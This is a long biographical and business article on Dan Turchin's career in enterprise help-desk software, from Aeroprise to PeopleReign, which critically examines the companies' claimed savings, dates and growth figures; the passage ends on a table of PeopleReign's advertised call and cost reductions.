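# Dan Turchin: enterprise software founder, PeopleReign chief executive and podcast host

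## Early career and Aeroprise, to 2011

Dan Turchin is a Silicon Valley software founder. According to Constellation Research's *Daniel Turchin*, he hosts the podcast "AI and the Future of Work", invests in start-ups and runs PeopleReign, which sells AI software for answering employees' IT and human resources questions. Since 2000 he has built software for company help desks, first to move the work onto phones and later to automate part of it. He now also comments publicly on how AI affects jobs.

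### How a help desk works

A help desk is the team that an organisation's staff contact when their technology fails or they need something new. IT service management (ITSM) covers the processes and software behind it. The basic unit is the ticket, a record of one employee's request or fault from opening to resolution.

When an employee's laptop won't connect to the office network, she phones the help desk and reaches a live agent (a person, not software). The agent opens a ticket, records who she is, which machine she has and what has gone wrong, and gives the ticket a category and a priority. The priority usually sets a response deadline, because many IT departments promise the rest of the company fixed response times in a service-level agreement. Next the agent searches the knowledge base, a library of known problems and their fixes. If the cause is a wrong setting, the agent may correct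 it during the call and close the ticket. Otherwise the ticket goes to a specialist, such as a network technician, who reads the notes, looks up the equipment's history and goes to inspect it. The technician might find a dead port on a switch and move the cable to another one. The technician then writes down what worked, the employee confirms that she is online, and the ticket closes.

A request for something new, such as a software licence, needs no diagnosis, but a manager often has to approve the cost before anyone fulfils it. Software companies therefore tend to sell one module for faults, which they call incidents, and another for service requests.

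Much of the cost of support is people's time. Software sellers can offer to save some of that time by helping technicians close tickets faster, or by providing self-service, which lets employees file requests or solve problems without talking to a live agent. Aeroprise, Turchin's first notable company, started with tools for technicians and added self-service late.

### Stanford and first jobs

Turchin holds a BS in industrial engineering and a BA in sociology from Stanford, according to *Veteran Product Chief To Help Drive Leading IT Incident Response Automation Platform* (2015), the press release in which BigPanda, a later employer, announced his hiring. The data aggregator Zonebourse dates his undergraduate degree to 1999.

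BigPanda also listed engineering jobs at the Walt Disney Company, the consultancy Accenture and Searchbutton, which provided search functions for other firms' websites. Zonebourse lists the same three employers, with Accenture under its older name, Andersen Consulting. Neither source gives dates for the jobs. If Turchin graduated in 1999 and started Aeroprise in 2000, he had little time in between for three jobs, so some were probably short or overlapped with his studies. Zonebourse also names him as founder of Kwaish, a maker of wireless infrastructure software, but his own biographies don't mention it.

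### Aeroprise and the technician's phone

Turchin co-founded Aeroprise in 2000 and ran it as chief executive until its sale, according to his biography at the trade site ITChronicles. Zonebourse's *Dan Turchin* lists the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and its operations in Bangalore.

Aeroprise came to depend on other companies' software, above all Remedy, a help-desk product for large organisations. BMC Software, a Houston company that sells programs for running corporate IT, bought Remedy in 2002. Such programs ran on a desktop computer connected to a company server, which was awkward for technicians who spent the day in server rooms and on factory floors. *We've Got the Remedy* (2001), in Supply & Demand Chain Executive, reported that in August 2001 Remedy released a free BlackBerry utility, without technical support, to accompany its existing product for early web-enabled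 phones. Aeroprise therefore had to offer something that companies would pay for when Remedy was giving a basic version away.

What it offered was a gateway, which is to say a server that sits between the phones and the help-desk system, together with tools and code for rearranging the desktop program to fit a small screen. The clearest account of it in use is Computerworld New Zealand's *Helpdesk software goes mobile*, on a version for BMC Service Desk Express, a help-desk product for mid-sized organisations. The software ran on BlackBerry and Windows Mobile devices and on the Palm Treo, an early smartphone. When a new request came in from one of a technician's regular customers, the phone alerted the technician automatically. The technician could then:

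1. download the request with its details;
2. call up the repair and maintenance history of the server or switch in question;
3. search a knowledge base of problems and fixes;
4. update the ticket and clear it from the phone.

The work follows the same order as in the laptop example, but without the walk back to the desk to read the next ticket or write up the last one.

One customer, Lennox International, a maker of heating and cooling equipment with 15,000 employees, gave the BlackBerry version to its field technicians, who could receive, update, reassign and create tickets on the phone. A web console let users choose which fields, alerts and rules from Remedy to carry over. Lennox's IT director told TMCnet that after three months the department was meeting its service-level agreements almost 95 percent of the time, up from 85 percent, and was handling more cases with no extra technicians.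 These figures come from the companies involved, with no disclosed method or outside check. As part of the same effort, Lennox had also consolidated support for a dozen North American factories into Remedy. That alone could have improved response times, and the account does not separate its effect from that of the phones.

Aeroprise described itself as the world's most-deployed software for mobile IT service management. The claim may well have been true, but the field was small. In an essay written after the sale, Turchin recalled that five years earlier mobile ticket handling had drawn "universal interest" and eager early adopters but little use. He credited the change since then to the iPhone, launched in 2007, and to the spread of cheap, easy-to-use smartphones that followed.

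### The 2010 self-service app and Rhomobile

In January 2010 Aeroprise released a BlackBerry app for ordinary employees, built on BMC's Service Request Management product. Employees could submit and track requests, and managers could approve them from anywhere. Turchin, the chief executive, argued that more than two-thirds of American business workers were mobile and needed a way to do this outside the office. In its announcement, reprinted by Technology News in English as *Aeroprise Announces Availability of Smartphone App for BMC Software Service Request Management* (2010), the company said the cost per incident fell from $24 to $1.

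BMC Software's *BMC Remedy ITSM* (2011), the manual for a slightly later version, explains the steps most clearly. The phone holds a copy of the company's service catalogue. An employee picks a category and then an item, answers the questions attached to it and presses "Submit". The phone sends the answers in the background to a mobility server, which passes them to Remedy, where they become an ordinary service request. When something changes, for instance because a manager approves the request, Remedy alerts the mobility server, which updates the phone, and the phone rings or vibrates. No live agent has to type anything in, which was presumably meant to account for most of the $23.

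Aeroprise did not explain how it arrived at $24 for a call and $1 for a self-service request. Even if both figures are right, a buyer would also need to know what share of tickets employees will file through self-service to estimate the savings. In his essay, Turchin recounted a talk with a friend, Bruce Murray, who managed IT services at a global hardware company and had been using mobile Remedy products since 2009. Murray's company had launched a web portal for requests in 2010, hoping to take in 50 percent of tickets, and had cut help-desk staff in advance. The portal's share stayed at around 5 percent, and waiting times went up. Using Aeroprise's figures, the average cost per ticket would be $12.50 with a 50 percent share and $22.85 with a 5 percent share.

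Murray's explanation was that filing a request from a catalogue solved nobody's problem and was hardly better than phoning. He said traffic rose by 500 percent after the company added a search box that offered answers as well as services. Turchin agreed that "self service without integrated knowledge is useless." This is one anecdote, and Turchin told it for laughs while he had mobile software to promote. But his comment was a frank admission, since his company had recently been selling mobile request forms. His later companies, Astound and PeopleReign, set out to answer employees' questions rather than just record them.

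Aeroprise built the app with tools from Rhomobile, a start-up that Adam Blum founded in 2008. Phones then ran on several incompatible operating systems, and a company normally had to write an app separately for each one. Rhomobile's open-source framework, Rhodes, let developers write an app once, in web technologies that many already knew, and turn it into native apps for iPhone, BlackBerry, Windows Mobile, Android and Symbian. When Computerwoche published *One way to build mobile-friendly apps for all devices*, Rhomobile had 12 people and $1 million from vSpring Capital. A companion product, RhoSync, synchronized data between the phone and the server, so an employee could fill in a request without a signal and have it sent later. The app seems to have still used Rhomobile's code under BMC's label, since the default administrator account in the 2011 manual is "rhoadmin".

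BigPanda called Turchin a founding board member of Rhomobile, the company that made RhoSync, and Zonebourse dates his seat from 2008 to 2011, a period that includes the app's release. The 2010 announcement quoted him praising RhoSync but did not mention that he was on Rhomobile's board. Such ties are common among start-ups, and there may have been no better tool for the job, but he was not a disinterested customer.

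Motorola Solutions bought Rhomobile in 2011. One investor, Alta Ventures Mexico, completed the sale of its stake on 29 July, and Motorola announced the purchase on 10 October, according to LAVCA's *ALTA Ventures Mexico Sells Stake in Rhomobile to Motorola* (2011). The parties did not disclose the terms.

### The sale to BMC

By early 2011 Aeroprise's position had become less secure. In a February blog post for the research firm Forrester, *Why Are The ITMS Megavendors Not Addressing Empowered IT Operations Professionals?*, Peter O'Neill described searching the websites of the four largest sellers of IT management software for mobile versions of their products. Only BMC had one, and it came from Aeroprise, a partner whose product BMC's sales staff could sell. O'Neill admitted that he had not asked the companies and that they might object. But two younger competitors, ServiceNow and Spiceworks,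 were building mobile access into their own products. Aeroprise sold it as an add-on, largely to BMC's customers, and had reason to worry about how long they would keep buying it separately.

On Thursday 7 July 2011, BMC announced that it was buying Aeroprise. BMC declined to name the price, and Xconomy's *BMC Software Acquires Aeroprise for Undisclosed Sum* (2011) gives none. BMC renamed the product BMC Mobility for IT Service Management and offered it on iPhone, iPad, BlackBerry, Android and Windows Mobile. According to APMdigest's *BMC Software Acquires Aeroprise* (2011), BMC also promised productivity gains of "30 percent or more" for technicians who no longer had to return to their desks. This figure, too, was reported by the company.

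Rohit Gupta, the BMC vice president in charge of service support products, told Patrick Thibodeau of Computerworld that buying Aeroprise would align the two companies' future products and bring in expertise in mobile development. Fred Broussard, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, told Thibodeau that BMC was getting a platform for building more mobile tools, and that the iPad was probably a key reason customers wanted them.

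Brenon Daly of 451 Research wrote in *A new frontier in IT management M&A* that ITSM had seen a great many acquisitions, but none focused on mobile capabilities until BMC bought Aeroprise. In a later post, *Renewed rumors in MDM M&A, spotlight on Fiberlink*, 451 Research said BMC had "nibbled" at the mobile market and called the purchase primarily a technology transaction, meaning that BMC wanted the product more than the revenue. The purchase was probably small for a company with annual revenue of about $2.1 billion, but without a public price, outsiders can't tell how well Aeroprise's founders and investors did from it.

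BMC bought Aeroprise in July 2011, according to reports at the time in Xconomy and APMdigest. O'Neill had found Aeroprise still trading as a separate partner that February, and Zonebourse lists Turchin as chief executive until 2011. Several of his biographies, including those at ITChronicles and on the site of his podcast, AI and the Future of Work, wrongly date the sale to 2010. Daly noted that BMC had been selling Aeroprise's products under its own brand for about a year before the purchase, so the change may have seemed to insiders to come in 2010. But the biographies may just as easily have copied a simple error from one another.

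Turchin soon left BMC, the buyer. Zonebourse lists him as a senior director there in 2011 and, from the same year, at ServiceNow.

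## Product executive, Astound and InsightFinder, 2011 to 2021

### ServiceNow, AccelOps and BigPanda

After BMC, Turchin joined ServiceNow, a competitor of Aeroprise that sold help-desk software customers used over the internet instead of running it on their own servers. He was senior director of product strategy there until 2014, according to Zonebourse, the only source that dates the job.

ServiceNow did well in those years. It went public in 2012, and its shares rose 37 percent on the first day. By January 2015 it was worth close to $9.7 billion, and more than 2,500 businesses used its software for help desks, facilities and human resources requests, according to Fortune (2015). Turchin's biographies give his title but not the products he worked on, so it's hard to tell how much he contributed. BigPanda's chief executive, Assaf Resnick, later called him "an early product leader at ServiceNow",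 though Resnick was introducing him as a new hire at the time.

On 18 September 2014 AccelOps (2014) announced that it had hired Turchin from ServiceNow as chief product officer. AccelOps software monitored a company's servers, storage, networks and applications from a single screen and sent an alert when it detected unusual behavior, which could mean a security breach or a failing machine. Turchin said he had "never been around a more passionate, enthusiastic customer base." He stayed for eight months at most. AccelOps is now part of the security company Fortinet.

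BigPanda announced him as vice president of product on 28 May 2015. The company was founded in 2012 and had backing from Sequoia Capital, Mayfield and Battery Ventures, according to Goldin's *BigPanda Joins the Vendor Forum*. Its software sorted the alerts produced by other companies' monitoring programs. A large company may run several such programs, and one fault can set off all of them. If a network switch fails, for example, every server behind it appears to be offline, every application on those servers reports an error, and technicians may get hundreds of alerts.

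BigPanda's software collected the alerts, put them into a common format and added details such as which part of the business each machine served. It then grouped related alerts into a single incident and checked them against recent changes to the equipment, since such changes often cause faults. According to a later BigPanda page, customers could write the grouping rules themselves or have machine learning suggest them.

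This work differed from Aeroprise's. A help-desk ticket usually begins with a person who has noticed a problem, whereas BigPanda started from machine data, more of it than anyone could read. BigPanda called itself a data science platform, meaning that it used statistics and machine learning to find patterns in that data. AccelOps had used some statistics too, but Turchin didn't discuss the subject publicly until he was at BigPanda, where he said that its data science helped IT teams make sense of "enormous volumes of machine data". His next company applied similar methods to tickets.

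### Founding Astound

Turchin co-founded Astound, originally called Neva, with Naghi Prasad. Prasad was chief executive and Turchin was chief product officer. Prasad had a doctorate in artificial intelligence and had been chief technology officer of Tapjoy. He had also started Deep Forest Media, an advertising technology company that the Japanese internet group Rakuten bought in 2015.

Astound's founding date is uncertain. TechCrunch's *Led by LA-based March Capital, Astound raises $15.5 million* (2019) reported that Turchin left ServiceNow in 2014 to launch the company. That can't be right as stated, because AccelOps and BigPanda both announced his hiring after he left ServiceNow and before he launched Astound. The company directory Employbl gives 2016, which would fit, but its entry for Astound has serious errors. The safest estimate is that Astound began after May 2015 and before January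 2018, when it came out of "stealth", the period when a start-up avoids publicity.

TechCrunch also reported Turchin's remark that Astound was the seventh company he had been involved with that used technology to help employees. He did not found seven companies, but the total comes to seven if it includes his employers and Rhomobile, where he sat on the board.

### What Astound's software did

Astound launched on 30 January 2018 in Menlo Park, California. Customers kept their existing help-desk systems, such as ServiceNow, BMC's products or Jira, and Astound's software read the tickets stored there and acted on them. Astound (2018) divided the product into four applications in its launch announcement, and VentureBeat reported the same four functions.

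| Application | Who used it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | The help desk | Gave each new ticket a category and assigned it to a live agent |
| Advise | Live agents | Collected relevant information from other systems and added it to the ticket |
| Answers | Employees | Answered questions and took requests by chat, voice or web portal |
| Analyze | Managers | Showed trends in tickets and in the help desk's performance |

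Predict automated the help desk's job of reading each ticket and deciding which team should handle it. Sending a ticket to the wrong team wastes time. If a report of a faulty network port goes to the laptop team, the employee waits while that team discovers that the problem isn't theirs and passes it on. A company with years of closed tickets has a record of which team solved each one, and a machine learning program can learn from those examples to sort new tickets.

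Advise helped technicians after the ticket arrived. To fix the laptop that won't connect, a technician might need the machine's history, recent network changes and notes on similar faults, all stored in different places. Astound's software gathered them on the ticket. Aeroprise had let technicians look up much of this on a phone, but they had to know what to search for.

Answers, the virtual agent, conversed with employees and either resolved their requests or passed them on. It was the first of Turchin's products to give employees answers, which Aeroprise's request forms had not done. According to Astound (2019), it searched email, shared databases, spreadsheets and web pages as well as the official knowledge base.

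In February 2018, Astound (2018) described a version of the virtual agent for the workplace chat program Slack. Employees could type a problem in ordinary words, reset a password or check on an open request. The software used the surrounding words to interpret a phrase. In Astound's example, it would interpret "Salesforce isn't running" as a fault in the sales program Salesforce, not as a remark about the sales team's fitness.

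When the virtual agent couldn't solve a problem, it opened a ticket and chose a live agent. It attached a transcript of the conversation and links to similar resolved tickets, so in principle the employee didn't have to explain everything again. This hand-off used three of Astound's four applications, which was a reason to sell them together.

Analyze gave managers charts of how the help desk was performing and what employees kept asking about. If 200 people a month asked the same question about expenses, a manager could fix the expenses form or write a clearer guide.

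### Investors and customers

Astound raised $27 million in two rounds. Vertex Ventures and Pelion Venture Partners jointly led the first, an $11.5 million Series A, with The Hive, Moment Ventures and Slack's investment fund, the Slack Fund, also investing. The Slack version of the virtual agent followed three weeks after the Series A announcement. On 23 April 2019 Astound announced a $15.5 million Series B, led by March Capital Partners. All the earlier investors except The Hive took part.

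Astound named two customers, McDonald's and Adidas. VentureBeat reported at the launch that both were already using the software with their own staff, and called this a major accomplishment for such a young company. Both suited the product well, because a virtual agent saves more money when employees ask the same question more often. Neither company seems to have published results.

By April 2019 Astound said it had more than doubled its number of customers in a year, but it did not say how many it had. The announcement quoted an unnamed IT director at a large insurer and Yogesh Khanna, chief technology officer of General Dynamics Information Technology, an Astound partner that runs computer systems for the US government. Khanna said Astound's technology could help federal employees, soldiers and veterans, but he did not mention any agency that had bought it. *How Enterprise Software Company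 Astound Uses AI To Improve Employee Service* (Anderson, 2019) repeated most of the announcement and added little original reporting.

Astound exhibited at ServiceNow's annual conference in May 2019, since it depended on larger companies' customers much as Aeroprise had.

### The claimed savings

Astound said at its launch that its software cut calls to the help desk by up to 70 percent and the average time to resolve a problem by up to 60 percent, and reduced the cost per ticket from an average of $25 to $1.50. It did not publish a method, name the customers behind the figures, or say how long the measurements ran. The phrase "up to" suggests that the figures describe the best cases.

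The $1.50 cost can apply only to tickets that the software resolved by itself. If 70 percent of tickets went to the virtual agent at $1.50 each and live agents handled the rest at $25, the average would be $8.55. That is a cut of about two thirds, while going from $25 to $1.50 is a cut of 94 percent. Even $8.55 may be too low, since the virtual agent would take the easy problems and leave the live agents with those that need more time.

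The starting figure of $25 may be an industry rate rather than a figure from Astound's customers. Turchin told the technology podcast Software Engineering Daily (2021) that companies typically paid an outside help desk $22 to $25 per call, citing the Help Desk Institute, an industry body. Aeroprise had used $24 in 2010. If $25 was an industry rate, Astound was comparing its software with a typical help desk, and a customer whose own help desk was cheaper would have saved less.

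The product may still be worth buying. Cutting password calls by even a third would matter to a company the size of McDonald's, but the published figures aren't enough to show that any customer did so.

### Turchin's departure and Astound's fate

While at Astound, Turchin took on several outside roles. Zonebourse lists him as an adviser from 2017 to 2019 to Tooso, which made search software for online shops. It also lists him as a member of the investment committees of Sterling Road from 2018 and Alumni Ventures from 2019. Sterling Road makes early investments of $25,000 to $50,000. In May 2019 he joined the board of Auger.AI, which sells tools that automate parts of building a machine learning model.

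No reliable source says when he left Astound. He was still its chief product officer in the April 2019 announcement, and by the second half of 2020 he was working for InsightFinder. He either left between those dates or stopped working at Astound without a formal exit.

Episode titles from his podcast, *AI and the Future of Work*, are weak evidence of when he left Astound. He started the podcast while working there, and several early titles listed on Mofibo, an audiobook and podcast service, introduce him as co-founder and chief product officer. One also names Astound. Later titles leave out this introduction. The first dated episode after the change, an interview with the IT consultant Barclay Rae, is listed as appearing on 29 March 2020. Turchin may have left Astound by then, or he may just have chosen shorter titles.

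It is also unclear what became of Astound, as there is no reliable report that it was bought or closed. The directory Employbl marks it as acquired, but also lists it in Concord, California, with 500 to 1,000 employees and Jim Holanda as chief executive. Holanda ran Astound Broadband, an unrelated cable and internet provider. The entry combines one company's description with the other's details, so the "acquired" label is not evidence that Turchin's start-up was sold.

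Turchin's own biographies suggest that Astound didn't end in a notable sale. In AI and the Future of Work he notes that BMC acquired Aeroprise and that AccelOps is now Fortinet, but says only that he "co-founded Astound". If Astound had been bought, he would probably have named the buyer too. This is only an inference, and a quiet sale of the technology or the staff remains possible. In 2021 Turchin gave McDonald's as an example of a PeopleReign customer, but he didn't explain whether any contract or code had come from Astound.

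### InsightFinder

Turchin's next job, at InsightFinder, again involved machine data. Helen Gu, a computer science professor at North Carolina State University, founded the company in Raleigh in 2015 to sell the results of her research. It works in AIOps, the use of machine learning on data from computer systems to detect, predict and diagnose faults. Its software was supposed to give a warning hours before something went wrong, whereas BigPanda's grouped alerts afterward.

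The software reads logs, metrics, traces and changes, the four kinds of data Turchin listed in *How Leading Apps Use AI-First Incident Prediction to Eliminate Outages*. Logs are records that programs write about what they are doing. Metrics are measurements taken over time, such as a server's memory use. A trace follows one request, such as a customer's payment, through all the programs that handle it. Changes include software updates and new settings.

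Older monitoring tools raise an alarm when a measurement passes a threshold set by a technician, such as 90 percent memory use. These tools miss problems that build up below the threshold, and they raise false alarms on machines that normally run close to it. InsightFinder uses unsupervised machine learning, so nobody has to label past data as healthy or faulty. The program learns each system's usual behaviour and gives new data an anomaly score based on how far it departs from that behaviour.

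Suppose that after an update, a program never releases the memory it has used. Memory use rises slowly overnight, which is unusual for that server, but stays under 90 percent, and unfamiliar errors appear in the logs. A person who saw only one of these signs might ignore it. Software that monitors both can recognise a pattern that tends to precede a crash, warn technicians and identify the update as the likely cause. The technicians then have time to undo the update before anyone notices a fault.

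InsightFinder (2020) reported in its review of 2020 that it predicted incidents with more than 90 percent accuracy and an average warning of about five hours. These figures also come from the company, and accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. If a system fails in one hour out of every hundred, a program that never predicts a failure will be right 99 percent of the time. Buyers need to know how many warnings were false and how many failures the software missed, but the company gave neither number. Turchin's estimate that customers typically saved $30,000 to $50,000 a month in downtime has the same weakness.

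The research behind the software is better supported than the sales figures. InsightFinder won grants from the US National Science Foundation, including awards of $750,000 and $500,000 under its programme for small businesses, and Google licensed the technology. The company named Dell, Credit Suisse and China Mobile as customers. Credit Suisse had also helped fund the research, so it knew the product better than a typical buyer would. By January 2021 InsightFinder had raised $5.3 million, about a fifth as much as Astound.

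Turchin became chief executive of InsightFinder, and Gu became chief technology officer. The two had met in 2020, according to GrepBeat, a North Carolina technology news site. InsightFinder did not announce his hiring until its year-end review of 31 December, which gives no starting date. Zonebourse lists him as a director from July 2020. His podcast is consistent with a start that summer. An episode on the future of IT operations came out on 22 August, and a panel with guests from Dell and Credit Suisse followed soon after.

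GrepBeat still described Turchin as InsightFinder's chief executive in January 2021, and he told the site that joining the company had felt "meant to be." He didn't stay long, though neither he nor InsightFinder seems to have announced his departure. CIO Influence's *Insightfinder, The Leading Ai Platform For IT Operations, Announced New Customers*, an undated later announcement, introduces a new chief revenue officer and $2 million in new investment without mentioning him. The staff directory The Org lists him as both chief executive and adviser at InsightFinder, and also as chief executive of PeopleReign.

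He most likely left the top job between January and September 2021. That September he introduced himself on Software Engineering Daily as the chief executive of PeopleReign, which had existed since 2020, according to PeopleReign (2022).

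## PeopleReign: founding, product and growth to 2026

### When the company began

PeopleReign is a small company in San Jose, California, and its founding date is uncertain. Turchin wrote in a July 2021 letter that it launched in 2016. The staff directory The Org lists him as chief executive from September 2019, and in March 2022 PeopleReign gave its founding year as 2020.

The best-supported year is 2020. In a blog post that accompanied the March 2022 announcement, Turchin wrote that the team had spent "the past two years" developing its virtual agent. A PeopleReign sales page, *Meet the most intelligent IT and HR virtual agent*, advertised a live demonstration for buyers on Wednesday 15 July. That date fell on a Wednesday in 2020 and not again until 2026, and the page clearly describes an early product.

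If so, PeopleReign was looking for customers in the same month that Turchin, according to Zonebourse, joined InsightFinder as a director. His involvement with the two companies therefore seems to have overlapped for a while, although the biography in Bytes and Banter's *Dan Turchin of PeopleReign* (2024) puts InsightFinder before PeopleReign. By April 2021 Thirdera (2021), a consultancy that installs ServiceNow's software, was quoting him as PeopleReign's chief executive.

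The 2016 date is doubtful because Turchin co-founded Astound around then. He may have been counting from when he first worked on the idea. He dates things loosely. In the 2022 post, for example, he traced PeopleReign to a journey that began 25 years earlier, when he was a student.

The July 2020 sales page quotes the chief information officer of a Fortune 100 company, who said the product had cut call volume by 65 percent. That would be a remarkably quick result for a company founded that year. Work may have begun in 2019, as The Org's date would allow, or the officer may have been describing a short trial.

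No source documents a transfer of code, staff or contracts from Astound to PeopleReign. PeopleReign started with four applications that did much the same jobs as Astound's, but a founder building a second product for the same market would probably choose similar applications anyway.

No source names a co-founder, although Turchin writes that "we" started the company. Krishnan (2025), in *PeopleReign Inc*, a University of Michigan teaching case, calls him simply the company's founder. PeopleReign's *Our Values* lists Matt Parker as head of technology and shows a two-member board made up of Turchin and Jonathan Perl of the investor Boulder Ventures.

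### How the software handles a request

On Software Engineering Daily in September 2021, Turchin explained how the virtual agent helps an employee who can't get a printer to work. She writes to it through Slack, Microsoft Teams, text message or email. Because she has signed in, the software can look up her location, her equipment, which printers she may use and whether she already has a ticket open. A live agent would have to ask her for most of this.

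The software then uses an ontology, a structured map of the concepts in a field and how they relate, to work out what she wants. Such a map might connect "printer" to drivers, toner and network settings, and to the many ways people complain about them. PeopleReign's ontology has two layers. All customers share the lower layer, which draws on public material such as product documentation, wikis and Reddit forums. The upper layer holds a single customer's policies, acronyms and locations, and overrides the lower one where they conflict. If the usual advice is to download a driver from the manufacturer but her employer forbids it, she should get her employer's answer.

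Each possible answer receives a confidence score, and the customer sets the minimum score the virtual agent needs to answer. Turchin said about 35 percent of questions lack enough context or are ambiguously worded. Others are outside the software's field, such as what the cafeteria is serving. In those cases the virtual agent is supposed to say it isn't sure and offer a live agent, or pass the employee to a virtual agent trained on the subject.

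The choice of minimum involves a trade-off between precision, the share of given answers that are right, and recall, the share of answerable questions that get a right answer. Lowering the minimum usually raises recall and reduces precision. Turchin described a control that might show an administrator that lowering the minimum by one notch would get eight percent more questions answered, with an additional two percent of them answered poorly. That could be worthwhile for a question about when benefits enrolment opens. For a question about mental health, he suggested a minimum of perhaps 85 percent, because a wrong answer can be worse than none.

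If the score is high enough, the virtual agent gives the employee instructions or does the job itself through a connected system, such as resetting a password. If it can't help, or the employee asks for a person, two other applications take over. Classify sends the ticket to a team according to skills, location and workload. Recommend shows the live agent likely fixes from sources such as the knowledge base and internal documents. When the live agent pins the right fix to the ticket, the software uses that choice to improve later recommendations.

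PeopleReign has since listed five applications in an announcement with Mosaic Consulting Group. The other two are Experience, which surveys employees about the service, and Insights, which looks for questions that need better answers.

Most human resources requests concern payroll, time off or benefits, and the right answer depends on the employer. They can also be private. The host asked about an employee who wants to know her rights before resigning but doesn't want to alarm anyone. Turchin advised against asking the virtual agent, because in the usual set-up the employer keeps the transcripts and live agents can read them.

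PeopleReign often advertises the size of its ontology, but it has been careless about whether it is counting concepts or questions. The 2020 sales page offered answers to about a million questions. In August 2021 PeopleReign (2021) announced support for nearly five million concepts. That same month Turchin told JAXenter (2021) that the software could answer about five million questions. The company also counted questions in its March 2022 announcement, but went back to concepts in its *HR Overview*. "Printer" is one concept, and people can ask hundreds of questions about it, or none that the software can answer. Neither count measures how often the answers are right.

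### Large language models

PeopleReign's 2021 product chose from existing answers and actions. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write a new answer from the documents it is given. PeopleReign adopted LLMs in December 2023 with SupportGPT, which it called the world's first LLM dedicated to IT and HR. In its announcement, *Introducing SupportGPT for employee service©, the world’s first LLM* (2023), the company said employees could now converse with their own data and customers could automate routine tasks "without risking hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact).

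That promise was too strong. Giving a model the company's own documents makes it less likely to invent a policy, but it can still misread a document or repeat one that is out of date. In the same release, PeopleReign (2023) sensibly had the software stay synchronised with customers' knowledge bases and cite its sources, so an employee can open the page and check.

In September 2024 PeopleReign added support for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and offered automated action on 5,000 common requests and a connection to Microsoft Entra, which controls who can log in to what (PeopleReign, 2024). The 2020 product could already reset passwords and take service requests, so automated action predated the LLMs, but its range had grown a great deal. By the end of the year the company was calling its products "AI agents".

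Using other companies' models probably also changed what PeopleReign had to sell. In 2021 Turchin credited the product's accuracy to its ontologies and its narrow field. A general model can now interpret "the printer on three is dead" without anyone mapping printers first, and competitors can license the same models. The connections to customers' systems, and the rules about who may do what in them, are harder to copy.

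The Summer 2026 release, which PeopleReign (2026) announced on 2 June, is mostly about those connections. Its main feature, Workflows, is a canvas where an administrator drags and drops the steps of a task that involves several systems. To prepare for a new employee, the administrator might have the software read the record in the HR system, create accounts, request a laptop, wait for a manager's approval and alert a live agent if any step fails.

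Connecting systems usually takes some code, so the release includes an Action Script Assistant. An administrator describes the task in ordinary language, and the assistant prompts for missing details and writes the script. The company says this cuts configuration from days to minutes, which may well be true for simple jobs. But someone still has to check that a script with access to staff accounts does what it should, and an administrator who needed help writing it may not be the best person to check it.

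Voice Mode lets employees speak to the virtual agent and hear its replies in several languages. Turchin had mentioned a voice portal in 2021, so the new part may have been carrying out a whole request by voice. Another tool reviews unresolved requests to find gaps in the knowledge base. The release also connected the virtual agent to Jira Service Management, a help-desk product, and to LumApps and Unily, which make company intranets.

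### Money, customers and partners

In 2021 PeopleReign claimed to be profitable with almost no outside investment. That is plausible for a company of its size, but PeopleReign is private and has not published accounts. In March 2022 it announced that it had raised $4 million from Boulder Ventures, Moxxie Ventures, Sterling Road and several individuals, including Sanju Bansal, a co-founder of the software company MicroStrategy. Astound had raised almost seven times as much. Sterling Road's share was probably small, and it is weaker evidence of outside confidence than the rest because Turchin sat on the firm's investment committee.

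JC2 Ventures, the firm of former Cisco chief executive John Chambers, made the next investment in December 2024. PeopleReign (2024) did not disclose the amount. It announced that annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, had grown by 600 percent in a year, but gave no starting figure.

Outside estimates make that growth hard to interpret. GetLatka's *PeopleReign revenue & funding*, an entry in a database of software companies, puts revenue at $1.4 million in April 2022 and about $2.7 million in October 2024, with 13 employees on both dates. Growth of 600 percent is a sevenfold increase, so if PeopleReign ended the year at $2.7 million, it started at about $390,000, far below the 2022 estimate. Revenue could have collapsed and recovered, but more likely GetLatka is wrong or the company was counting something narrower than total revenue. GetLatka gives no source for the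 2022 figure and labels the later one an estimate. Another database, LeadIQ, estimated about 31 employees in December 2025, so the company seems to have grown after Chambers's firm invested.

PeopleReign's claims about its customers are large for a company with annual revenue of $1.4 million. In 2021 Turchin described the software's buyers as organisations like McDonald's, Walmart, Boeing and Dell, and PeopleReign said that millions of employees used it. If it had two million users, that revenue would come to 70 cents per person per year. The company may have been counting everyone who worked for a customer, including people who had never opened the virtual agent.

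Most of the customers who praise PeopleReign in its announcements are anonymous. One, a senior director at a global bank, said in August 2021 that the bank had spent more than $2 million over two years on Microsoft's tools for building chatbots and Watson, IBM's AI software for businesses. The results were disappointing, and PeopleReign then cut call volume by 65 percent in six months. An insurer based in Zurich also replaced Watson with PeopleReign. PeopleReign's *Success Story* (2025) claims that one of Europe's largest IT service providers saves €5 million a year.

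PeopleReign relies on other firms to reach customers, as Aeroprise and Astound did. Thirdera began reselling its software in 2021. In August 2025 PeopleReign signed up Technology Partners, a technology services and staffing firm (PeopleReign, 2025), and a week later it added TalentLign, which advises HR departments (PeopleReign, 2025). Both firms may sell, install and support all of PeopleReign's products.

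PeopleReign has since focused much of its effort on customers of UKG, which makes software for payroll, scheduling and other HR work. In October 2025 it announced a partnership with COM4 Global, a consultancy that works with UKG's products. PeopleReign has a similar agreement with Mosaic, UKG's 2025 partner of the year, and in May 2026 it announced an alliance of several partners to serve UKG's customers. The focus makes sense because many of these customers employ shift workers, who often have questions about pay and hours and may not work at a desk.

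The risk is that large software companies will do the job themselves. According to the summary of Krishnan's case, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce are entering the market or planning to. PeopleReign's software works inside Microsoft Teams and on top of ServiceNow, so it also depends on two of the three. GetLatka puts ServiceNow's revenue at $13.3 billion, roughly 5,000 times its estimate for PeopleReign.

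### The claimed savings

PeopleReign's main selling point has been much the same since 2020.

| Date | Source | Fewer calls or tickets | Lower cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably July 2020 | PeopleReign, sales page | 65% | No figure |
| April 2021 | Thirdera, citing PeopleReign | 65% | 85% |
| March 2022 | PeopleReign | 65% | 90% |
| October 2025 | PeopleReign, with COM4 Global | 65% | 90% |
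| 2025 or later | PeopleReign, with Mosaic | 70% | 90% |

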